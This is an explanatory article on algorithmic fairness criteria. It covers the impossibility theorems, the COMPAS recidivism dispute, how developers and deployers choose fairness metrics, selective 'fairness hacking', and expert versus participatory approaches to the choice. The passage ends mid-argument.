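# Who decides which fairness criterion an algorithm satisfies

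## Fairness criteria and why one has to be chosen

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated predictions treat individuals and groups fairly. Lenders use such predictions to estimate who will default, employers to rank applicants, courts to judge who might be arrested again if released, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. Researchers test these systems against a fairness criterion, which is a statistical condition that a system must meet to count as fair. There are many such criteria, and Narayanan (2018) argued in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* that they reflect values and politics, so that a dispute over formulas is often also a moral dispute.

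In most real settings, it is mathematically impossible for human judges or software to satisfy every fairness criterion at once. Somebody therefore has to choose which criterion a system will meet, and people disagree about who that should be.

### Three criteria from one table

Suppose a system flags some people as likely to have a certain outcome, such as defaulting on a loan. Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they were flagged and whether they had the outcome.

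| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Does not have the property | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
| Has the property | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the property. A developer can move the cut-off above which the system flags people, or build a better predictor, but does not control the base rate. The three main group fairness criteria each require a ratio from the table to be the same in every group.

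Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, means that the system flags the same share of each group, so (TP + FP) divided by group size is equal across groups. It ignores whether the flags are right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thought it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

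The equal error rates criterion, technically called equalised odds, requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to each be the same across groups. The false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of people who turn out not to have the property whom the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate, FN/(FN + TP), is the share of people who turn out to have it whom the system misses.

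Equal precision requires that the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly, TP/(TP + FP), be the same in each group. The technical name for this criterion is predictive parity, and precision is also called positive predictive value (PPV). Calibration is a fuller version for systems that produce a score. Of the people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% in each group should turn out to have the property. A calibrated score can still fail equal precision once someone sets a cut-off, because the scores above it may be distributed differently in the two groups.

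The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false positive share, which divides the number of wrongly flagged people by the whole group rather than by only those without the property. The two can differ widely when the base rate is high.

### An example with two groups

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for loans. Half of group A would default, and a fifth of group B would. The lender refuses everyone its system flags. Under one rule, the system catches 70% of the future defaulters in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group are future defaulters, so precision is equal. Under a second rule, it still catches 70% of the future defaulters in each group, but the false positive rate is 20% in both, so the error rates are equal.

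| | First rule, A | First rule, B | Second rule, A | Second rule, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% | 78% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| False positive share | 15% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

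Under the first rule, people in group A who would have repaid the loan have grounds to object because they face a 30% chance of being refused, four times the chance for reliable borrowers in group B. The second rule removes this disparity, but more than half of the people it refuses in group B would have repaid. Switching from the first rule to the second reduces the number of people wrongly refused from 150 to 100 in group A and raises it from 60 to 160 in group B, though no applicant's behaviour has changed.

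Neither rule gives equal selection rates. A third rule could, by flagging 200 people in each group, 140 of them correctly. Precision would stay at 70% in both groups, but the system would catch 70% of the defaulters in group B and only 28% of those in group A.

The example generously assumes that the first two rules are both attainable. With a real score, a lender who wants fewer false positives in group A usually has to raise the cut-off there and miss more defaulters. Here the second rule wrongly flags 50 fewer people in group A without missing any more defaulters, and a lender with a predictor that good would want a strong reason not to use it. The example illustrates how the ratios are related, but not what any given data set will permit.

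### The identity behind the conflict

The ratios hang together through one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, N for its size, FPR and FNR for the two error rates, and PPV for precision. The people without the property number (1 − p)N, so the false positives are FPR × (1 − p)N. The people with it number pN, so the true positives are (1 − FNR) × pN. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), which means that the ratio of false to true positives, FP/TP, equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the two counts into that ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives the equation in Chouldechova:

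FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Under the first rule, the false positive rate is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 30%, for group A and 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 7.5%, for group B. Precision and the share of missed cases are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the first factor, which depends on the base rate. If base rates differ, a system with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, except where the base rate drops out of the equation. The main exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly.

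Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, people with the property being predicted must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. The last two are the counterparts of equal error rates. A score can meet all three only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

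Calibration requires the scores in a group to add up to the number of people in it with the property. Let p be the share of the group with the property, x the average score of people without it, and y the average score of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to 1 − y = x(1 − p)/p. The other two fairness conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, both equations can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human assessors. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that equal average scores across whole groups, the counterpart of equal selection rates, conflict with calibration whenever base rates differ, and with the other two conditions taken together.

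These theorems rule out satisfying all the criteria at once, but they do not imply that every gain on one criterion worsens another. A better predictor can reduce wrongful flags and missed cases in both groups at the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions, but how much the conditions must be relaxed depends on the numbers. In real data on criminal defendants, Chouldechova found that letting precision differ between groups by as little as five percentage points allowed a wide range of possible error rates.

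*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024), a survey of responses to the theorems, describes another partial escape, which is to let the system decline to judge some people. If the remaining cases have equal base rates across groups, the system can in principle meet every criterion on them. The other cases go to a human decision-maker, who faces the same mathematical limits. Raghavan attributes the problem to predicting risk, not to the use of algorithms to do it, and notes that the theorems apply equally to employment, housing and credit.

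### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in May 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. Northpointe developed this tool and sold it to courts and other criminal justice agencies. It scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing new crimes. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the software biased against black people.

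The evidence came from Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind the following figures, with every score above "low" treated as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
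|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as white defendants who were not arrested again to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who were arrested again were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have been labeled low risk. Northpointe answered that the right test was precision, which was roughly equal for the two groups, and that it had designed the tool to achieve this. It said the gap in error rates followed from applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

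Both sides could cite the same 805 black defendants, whom COMPAS flagged as higher risk but who had no new arrest. They were 45% of the black defendants with no new arrest, compared with 23% for white defendants. They were also 37% of the black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, compared with 41% for white defendants. Which group looks worse treated depends on the denominator, which is easy to confuse. In its reply to the company, ProPublica at one point mistakenly described the 45% as a share of higher-risk black defendants.

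Part of the dispute was about the cut-off. Northpointe objected that treating "medium" scores as flags inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited the company's user guide, according to which supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. It added that counting only "high" scores widened the disparity to three to one. No cut-off could have settled the matter, because the identity implies that with base rates of 51% and 39%, COMPAS's error rates must differ wherever its precision is equal. Northpointe was right that the pattern follows from the arithmetic, but that leaves open whether equal precision was the right goal.

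Each criterion matched the concerns of a different party. The tool's customers were mainly judges, as ProPublica pointed out. A judge cares about precision, which is how likely a defendant with a given score is to be arrested again, and whether it is the same for black and white defendants. Northpointe dismissed the error figures as having "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being labeled high-risk anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

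Defendants also have some stake in precision, because if a high score predicted reoffending less reliably for one race than for the other, judges would have a reason to interpret the same score differently by race. The public was not a party to the argument but bears much of the harm from false negatives. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone.

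Chouldechova used a hypothetical sentencing policy to show how the error rates could affect defendants. Under this policy, everyone flagged gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the maximum were one year longer than the minimum, Broward's figures imply that black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

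All these figures count arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to the FBI statistics current at the time. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, the base rates partly measure policing, and every ratio calculated from them is distorted too.

Chouldechova estimates that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest. A less drastic option is to let precision differ. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and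 rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. Using the identity, one can estimate that at 69% precision, matching the white false positive rate would spare roughly 380 black defendants a wrongful higher-risk label but give a low-risk label to some 430 more who did have a new arrest.

Northpointe had no comment on that research, and Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores. People wrongly labelled high-risk under equal precision kept those labels. Choosing a different criterion would have moved errors from some people to others. Equal error rates would have removed many of those labels but left more of the risk with people harmed when someone labelled low-risk commits a crime.

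## Who makes the choice today

Northpointe designed COMPAS for equal precision, and Broward County kept using it after ProPublica's criticism. As in this case, the developer, which builds the system, commonly decides what counts as fair, often without presenting this as a choice. The deployer, which uses the system to make decisions about people, accepts the result or adjusts it. The people scored can sometimes complain, but they seldom hold a decision right, meaning recognised authority to make, veto or revise the choice.

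### From prediction to deployment

The fairness criterion is only one of several choices that determine who bears a system's mistakes. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, treat hiring software as the best-documented case. An employer may use one vendor's software to read résumés and another's to rank applicants, then set its own cut-off for interviews. The choices are usually divided roughly as follows.

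| Choice | Who normally makes it | Who normally does not |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Vendor, sometimes with the employer's managers | Applicants |
| Which groups to compare | Vendor's data scientists, within legal limits | Applicants |
| Which criterion to test | Vendor's data scientists | Applicants, most employers |
| How large a gap to tolerate | Vendor or employer, with a benchmark from regulators in the US | Applicants |
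| Where to set the cut-off | Vendor or employer | Applicants, auditors |
| What to publish | Vendor and employer, within legal limits | Applicants, auditors |
| Whether to deploy | Employer's managers | Applicants, auditors |

No data set records who would have been a good employee, so somebody has to choose a stand-in for the model to predict, such as whom the firm hired in the past. This choice matters because a model trained on past hiring can have equal error rates across groups and still reproduce the old recruiters' prejudices, since an "error" is then any prediction that differs from what those recruiters did. Of the three main group criteria, only equal selection rates avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right.

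According to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), data scientists usually decide which attribute defines the groups and which metric to compare them on. They have more than fifty proposed metrics to choose from, and most software for measuring fairness is also aimed at them. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) observed in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, a review of 310 articles, that data scientists get little help with the choice.

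American employment regulators supply a benchmark for the size of the gap, called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the employer has to show that its procedure is job-related. An employer that advances half of the men should advance at least 40% of the women. Whoever picks the stage at which the rates are compared can affect whether an employer meets the benchmark, because, as Sharma and Molamohammadi note, it remains unclear whether the rule applies to screening, to interviews or only to final hiring.

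The cut-off can easily be mistaken for a technical setting. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) reports that people in developer roles dominated the early stages of the public-sector systems it examined. They made choices such as how to balance false positives against false negatives, sometimes without guidance from anyone who knew the policy area. So public ownership of a system doesn't guarantee that public officials make these choices.

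Publication and deployment are the choices outsiders might hope to influence. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted one. Applicants can file complaints, contest decisions or opt out of automated screening, though they may not know how opting out will affect their chances.

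### How teams pick a criterion

The people who build these systems seem to improvise a good deal. In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 machine learning practitioners for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025). The practitioners came from seven large technology companies, each with over a billion customers a year, and all worked on recommender systems, which select the posts, products or jobs that a user sees. They typically began with metrics left over from earlier projects, which one of them called "intuition-based", and ended a project with more than five new ones. They seldom took metrics from academic research, which they found hard to adapt or had no time to read. When the interests of two user groups conflicted, they had no standard procedure for deciding between them.

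Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, found a wider range of practice among 26 practitioners whose backgrounds spanned 23 countries. One participant compared several formal criteria, including equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. At least seven relied on general measures of performance instead. One said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A model can pass that test while making nearly all its mistakes about one group, so this team had in effect made no decision about how errors should be distributed between groups.

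Teams mostly consult people inside the organisation or among its customers. Boufaied and colleagues' participants mentioned consulting supervisors, clients, domain experts, testers and, in one case, the finance department. The study sorts the people who interpret fairness requirements into technical and domain experts, managers, and operational teams, with no category for the people being scored. The team that met with the finance department decided not to use "special abilities" as an input. That may not have protected anyone, because, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out, a model can often infer a disability from other information.

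A team can also be consulted without having the right to decide. At the companies that Yan and colleagues studied, the legal team could forbid the use of a sensitive attribute, and engineers treated its "no" as final. The fairness team usually got involved only after the system had gone live for testing, and most engineers said they could decide whether to act on its feedback. One engineer would normally remove a single feature on request but wanted "another broader discussion" before doing anything that took a lot of work.

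Business aims explain much of this. All 11 participants in that study spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, and most were neutral about spending more. Most of Boufaied and colleagues' participants left fairness out when it competed with performance or a deadline, and one called it "a cherry on top of the cake". A few put it first and said they would extend a deadline to get it right. Another participant said a team would put fairness aside unless it was an explicit product requirement. A paying client who insists on a criterion therefore has a reasonable chance of getting it, which gives clients more power than they may realise.

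The available data also limit the choice. A team cannot compare error rates for a group it never recorded, and 12 of the 26 participants reported problems such as unbalanced, missing or inaccessible data. Engineers at large platforms, by contrast, told Yan and colleagues that they had thousands of user groups and could not check them all, so somebody had to decide which ones to check.

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018). Only 21% of respondents said that their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none. About half said that their teams often discovered serious problems only after deployment. One engineer expected to learn of them when "someone raises hell online". *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes how Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness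 checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, while recognising that a procedure alone could not resolve conflicts between values. By 2022, all of Yan and colleagues' participants worked at companies with a dedicated fairness team. Despite the added staff and procedures, engineers still made most of the choices.

None of these samples represents the industry. Holstein and colleagues recruited partly through referrals and sought out teams whose products had already drawn press coverage for bias, so they probably reached unusually motivated people. Recommender systems also differ from tools that score borrowers or defendants. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) notes that researchers have often studied one group at a time, frequently practitioners. There is less evidence about how clients and managers see their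 own part in the choice.

### What keeps the choice out of other hands

A rejected applicant may suspect that a hiring tool misses qualified women more often than qualified men. To check, she would need every applicant's score and sex, the cut-off, and some evidence of who was qualified, but she has only her own rejection letter. The employer knows how well the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. The vendor has the code and the training data. Job platforms such as LinkedIn hold applicant data that an auditor would need, but they have no obligation to share it.

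Trade secrecy protects this division. Employers are legally liable for the tools they use, but they often receive only a high-level summary of a tool and cannot inspect its algorithm. Under New York's audit law, a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle, because someone with all the records would still have to know which of the many possible ratios to calculate. A legislature could lift the secrecy fairly quickly, but giving applicants the necessary skills or paid experts would take longer.

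The result is a power asymmetry in which one party can set or change the criterion and the people affected cannot hold it accountable. Vendors do not control everything, though, and may know little about how their tools perform once a customer has installed them. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if every company cooperated, no single one could see enough to audit the whole system. A résumé-reading tool may pass its own bias test and still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and cut-off. The combined system may then meet a criterion that nobody chose, or none at all, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the outcome and does not help the applicant.

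### Three forms of power

Political theorists, most famously Steven Lukes, distinguish three forms of power: making a decision, setting the options others choose from, and shaping what people want or think is right. Someone can gain one of these without the other two, as the case of COMPAS shows.

In *ACROCPoLis*, Aler Tubella, Coelho Mollo and colleagues (2023) analysed the case with a framework for who can influence an allocation and how. They identified four relevant actors: Northpointe as the designer, the policymakers who approved the tool, the judges who used it, and the defendants. Northpointe and ProPublica agreed that judges had the final power to use or ignore a score. Northpointe played down the control it had through its design. ProPublica emphasised that public officials could limit the information fed into the system, and that judges might rely on the scores too much despite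 instructions not to. Defendants controlled none of this, and lost some of their autonomy when judges' decisions reflected the groups the defendants seemed to belong to.

A judge could therefore decide about each defendant, but only with the score that Northpointe had built. She could disregard a 9 out of 10, but she had no version with equal error rates to use instead, because Northpointe decided whether to offer one. The officials who approved the tool may have had more power than they used, since a large customer can make a fairness criterion a condition of purchase. Aler Tubella and colleagues call this kind of power, over what another actor controls, second-order power. Their analysis draws on the positions the two sides took in the dispute, so it is better evidence of how much control each side attributed to each actor than of what happened when the county adopted the tool.

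People invited to help choose a fairness criterion may still have no say in which options they are given. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders weight eight fairness metrics to work towards a compromise, but the researchers chose the eight. For the metrics that compare similarly qualified people, they also decided what counts as similar, using one supposedly fair characteristic per data set. Someone who thinks that credit scores already reflect discrimination could put less weight on a metric that matches people by credit score, but could not replace it with a better one. Somebody does have to shorten a list of fifty metrics, though, before most people can use it.

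*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues more broadly that the research field needs a different method. The impossibility theorems seem to imply that a developer can best promote fairness by choosing some formal definitions at the expense of others. But a choice among formulas leaves out the options of changing what happens to people with high scores or not scoring people at all.

Shaping what people think is fair is harder to observe. Northpointe held that COMPAS reflected a pattern it was never meant to change, and anyone who accepts this has no reason to ask for another criterion. ProPublica had no authority over the tool, but it gave people a reason to ask by publishing the error rates. Developers have an early advantage in this form of power, but others can exercise it too. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) argues that developers' own social norms enter their algorithms,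 and that algorithms often play a part in important decisions without people's knowledge. People who don't know that software ranked their applications are unlikely to have a view on how it should have ranked them.

### Choosing a test that makes a system look fair

A developer who controls the tests can also influence opinion without changing the system. The lender in the earlier example could truthfully advertise equal precision and leave out the unequal false positive rates. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call this kind of selective reporting "fairness hacking" and compare it to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant.

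Developers can choose a fairness metric after seeing the results of several. Meding and Hagendorff trained a standard model on American medical data to predict how much health care patients would use, then compared the results by race on twelve metrics. Four pointed to a bias against white people and eight against black people. A developer could report a correctly calculated result from either group.

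The other method is to change which groups go into the analysis. The data contained 134 two-valued attributes, including race and whether a person was widowed. The racial gap in the share of true cases the model caught was 12.1 percentage points, which was statistically significant when tested alone. Analysts who test many groups normally apply a stricter standard, because at the usual 5% level about seven of 134 comparisons would look significant by chance. Under that standard, the racial gap was no longer significant. A company could therefore make a gap statistically insignificant by adding irrelevant groups to its test. A critic could test many groups and report only the worst result, presenting a chance difference as a real gap.

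Whoever chooses the test data can also influence how fair a model appears. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) describes testing 61,440 versions of a model that predicted who had public health coverage. The researchers evaluated each version in 28 ways, without altering its predictions. They varied whether to compare all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else, whether to drop small groups, and which part of the population to test on, such as only Los Angeles or only citizens. Fairness scores ran from 0, for no gap in error rates, to 1. For 94.5% of the versions, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9.

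That figure probably exaggerates the problem for most real systems. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and when a group has only a few people, one or two mistakes can push its error rate to an extreme. The researchers also strongly discourage some of the options, such as excluding small groups. Still, a company could give a plausible reason for many of the 28 tests, and an outsider who saw only one result could not tell how the others came out.

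Both studies show what a developer could do, but neither measures how often developers do it. Meding and Hagendorff decline to accuse either side of the COMPAS dispute. The closest evidence from practice is an analysis, cited by Sharma and Molamohammadi, of 116 audits filed under New York's law. It found missing demographic data, opaque methods and unsuitable metrics. Some audits measured the demographic make-up of the candidates who advanced, rather than whether the tool had filtered out qualified candidates from some groups more than others. That could be deliberate, but a vague law and carelessness would produce much the same record.

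Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers choose and justify the groups and the metric before seeing any results, and report the margin of error. Registering the plan in advance would make it harder for developers to switch tests later, but it would not give anyone else a say in the plan.

General-purpose language models leave even more room to choose how to measure fairness, because they answer open-ended requests and often have no recorded outcome against which to count errors. One practitioner told Boufaied and colleagues about testing a chatbot by submitting the same query with Christian and Muslim cases. The practitioner's team called the chatbot fair if the results were equal. Stakeholders had said which sensitive attributes worried them, but the team wrote the requirements. The team also rephrased its queries many times and picked the wordings that made the chatbot react least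 to the sensitive attributes. This may be a sensible way to find good prompts for a product, but if the same queries also served as the fairness test, the team would have removed the evidence most likely to count against the chatbot.

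## The case for leaving the choice to experts

Many of the developers described above chose a criterion by habit, or without noticing they were making a choice. One remedy is to involve more people, and another is to leave the choice to experts such as philosophers, statisticians and specialists in lending or medicine. Those who favour experts think that some criteria are better than others for a given use, and that people with the relevant knowledge can tell which. If so, consulting everyone else is unnecessary, and harmful when it leads to a worse criterion.

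Few writers argue outright that experts should choose the fairness criterion. The best support for this view comes from work on what makes an algorithm fair or its decisions legitimate, most of which was not written to settle who should decide.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven criteria against an imaginary case. Hedden argues that the case's predictor of coin tosses is perfectly fair but violates ten of the criteria. A perfectly fair predictor can't violate a criterion that fairness requires, so Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the ten.

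In the imaginary case, everyone receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room and uses the only relevant information, and no other method could be expected to do better.

Suppose room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, room A gets nine heads from the first group and one from the second, while room B gets six from the first and four from the second.

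| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| All errors, as a share of the room | 20% | 40% |

The predictor violates equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision, but it satisfies calibration within groups because a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50/50 and so harder to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain the violations, since the base rates are the same in both rooms.

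If the argument works, ProPublica and Northpointe were both defending criteria that fairness doesn't require. The theorems would also be less troubling, since a conflict between a real requirement and a false one is not a dilemma. Hedden keeps calibration because without it the same score would be different evidence about two people, depending on their group.

Hedden allows that a violated criterion may still be a sign of unfairness, and that people can use a fair predictor unfairly. The best remedy may then be to change something other than the predictor. For example, a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour can help poorer drivers by cutting their taxes, without complicating the charge. A software vendor cannot cut taxes, however, and Hedden accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair predictor when other remedies are out of reach. A developer persuaded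 by the argument therefore still has a choice to make.

### From coins to people's records

Nobody has suffered discrimination for being in room A, and the room has no effect on the coin. Hedden concedes both points but replies that one counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute a claim about what fairness always requires. The argument can also be made with unjust data. If borrowers whose finances reflect real discrimination are sent to the two rooms at random, a calibrated predictor may again violate the other criteria, yet it treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

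That seems right, but the random assignment removes the link between group and disadvantage that makes race different from a room number. One could accept Hedden's argument and still hold that fairness requires equal error rates wherever group membership has affected people's finances or records.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a different reply, written with Viganò and other colleagues. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, whereas a lender has to predict one borrower's behaviour from the records of others. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine learning, where the other criteria might still be necessary. For instance, a model trained on few examples from one group may make more mistakes about that group, which cannot happen with labelled coins. The reply leaves a gap in Hedden's argument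 but does not show that any of the ten criteria is necessary.

The labels on the coins are also assumed to be correct, but real records may be wrong. For *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues trained a model to predict which Americans a doctor had diagnosed with diabetes, then compared its scores with data that included blood tests. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but especially for Asian, black and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they had less access to doctors. A score calibrated to diagnoses can therefore still misstate patients' risk of being ill. Experts can find such errors only if someone has collected better data.

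Calibration also permits discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants, many of whom live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy people.

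Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training with no fairness constraint often produces calibration. A company could therefore often adopt calibration as its criterion without changing its product, though that doesn't make it the wrong criterion.

### Choosing by consequences

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a later paper with the same title as the 2018 one, argue that designers should judge a decision rule by its consequences for people rather than by formal criteria. In their view, a rule is a bad choice if some available alternative would do better by the standards of everyone involved, and requiring equal rates across groups typically leads to such rules. They conclude that designers should compare the consequences of different rules directly instead of imposing that requirement.

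Diabetes screening is the clearest example. A test takes time and money, and by one medical estimate it is worthwhile for patients whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the risk for 18,000 patients from a national health survey and compared several screening policies.

| Policy | Cut-off for white patients | Cut-off for Asian patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
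| One cut-off | 1.5% | 1.5% | Screens 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients |
| Equal selection rates | About 1% | About 2.5% | Screens about 85% of each group |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% | Misses 0.7% of the cases in each group |

Both constraints would send low-risk white patients for tests that are not worth the trouble, and deny tests to Asian patients who could expect to benefit. Leaving race out of the model would do similar harm, with about 14% of Asian patients missing a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients having one they would be better off without.

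This is the best evidence that participation could do harm, because patients who voted for equal screening rates would probably be voting against their own interests. Lawmakers can make the same kind of mistake. An Idaho bill that never passed would have required tools that assess defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite it as an example of these criteria gaining influence among people who may not appreciate the criteria's shortcomings.

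### Whose consequences count

Screening is an easy case because there are enough tests for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues grant that the agreement in screening about what is valuable is probably the exception. Their harder case is a college that wants its students to be both diverse and academically prepared. They simulated a million applicants, gave the college room for a quarter of them, and applied five causal criteria, most of which depend on what would have happened if an applicant's race, or the college's decision, had been different. Each criterion led to a class that was less diverse and less prepared than one the college could have admitted.

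An expert can therefore tell the college to avoid those policies. Among the rest, however, the college can gain diversity only by giving up some preparation, and the simulation cannot show how much it should give up.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues quantify such a choice in a simplified simulation. A city has $10,000 to pay for rides to court, where missing a date can lead to jail. It has 5,000 black and 5,000 white residents with court dates, and the black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. If the city spends the money to get as many people as possible to court, 730 people who would otherwise have missed their date attend, and about 30% of the rides go to black residents. If it gives black residents half of the rides, the number falls to 710.

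Statistics cannot settle whether an equal share of the rides is worth 20 more missed court dates. The researchers polled 144 Americans, and only 19% chose the policy that got the most people to court. The majority could be wrong, but a designer who maximised attendance would impose a priority that most respondents did not share.

The same problem arises whenever someone uses a computer to find the best policy, because somebody first has to define "best". *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that an egalitarian might minimise the difference in benefit between groups, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls would maximise the benefit to the worst-off group. Suppose three policies give two equally large groups average benefits of 5 and 5, 9 and 6, or 14 and 4. The egalitarian would choose the first, the follower of Rawls would choose the second, and someone maximising the total benefit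 would choose the third. An expert could reasonably dismiss the first, since both groups do better under the second. Choosing between the second and the third depends on how far one group's gain can justify another's loss.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest choosing a fairness criterion by adapting the democratic mechanisms that societies use to write laws. They do not claim that experts can settle the choice, and their proposal would leave experts to work out the options and the drawbacks of each.

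### Legitimacy through results

Holm (2023) gives a more direct reason to think participation is unnecessary. Holm asks when patients should accept an algorithm's decision on whether to refer them to a specialist, even though some decisions will be wrong. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) treat Holm's position as a good example of judging a procedure by its outcomes.

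The argument starts from the premise that a decision is legitimate if an appropriate procedure produced it. Referral is meant to get a limited number of appointments to the patients who need them, so a referral procedure is appropriate if it does that well. Holm takes this to depend on the procedure's accuracy and on how fairly it distributes mistakes. Patients' ability to understand the algorithm does not matter in itself, and by the same reasoning, neither would their involvement in designing it.

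Accuracy alone would not be enough. Suppose an algorithm decides correctly for 90 of 100 patients, but all ten mistakes affect a minority of 20. Half of the minority would get the wrong decision and could fairly say that the algorithm does not work for them. If the mistakes were split five and five, the minority's error rate would still be 25%, against about 6% for the majority. With two mistakes in the minority and eight in the majority, both groups would have an error rate of 10%, but one group's mistakes might be missed diseases and the other's needless appointments.

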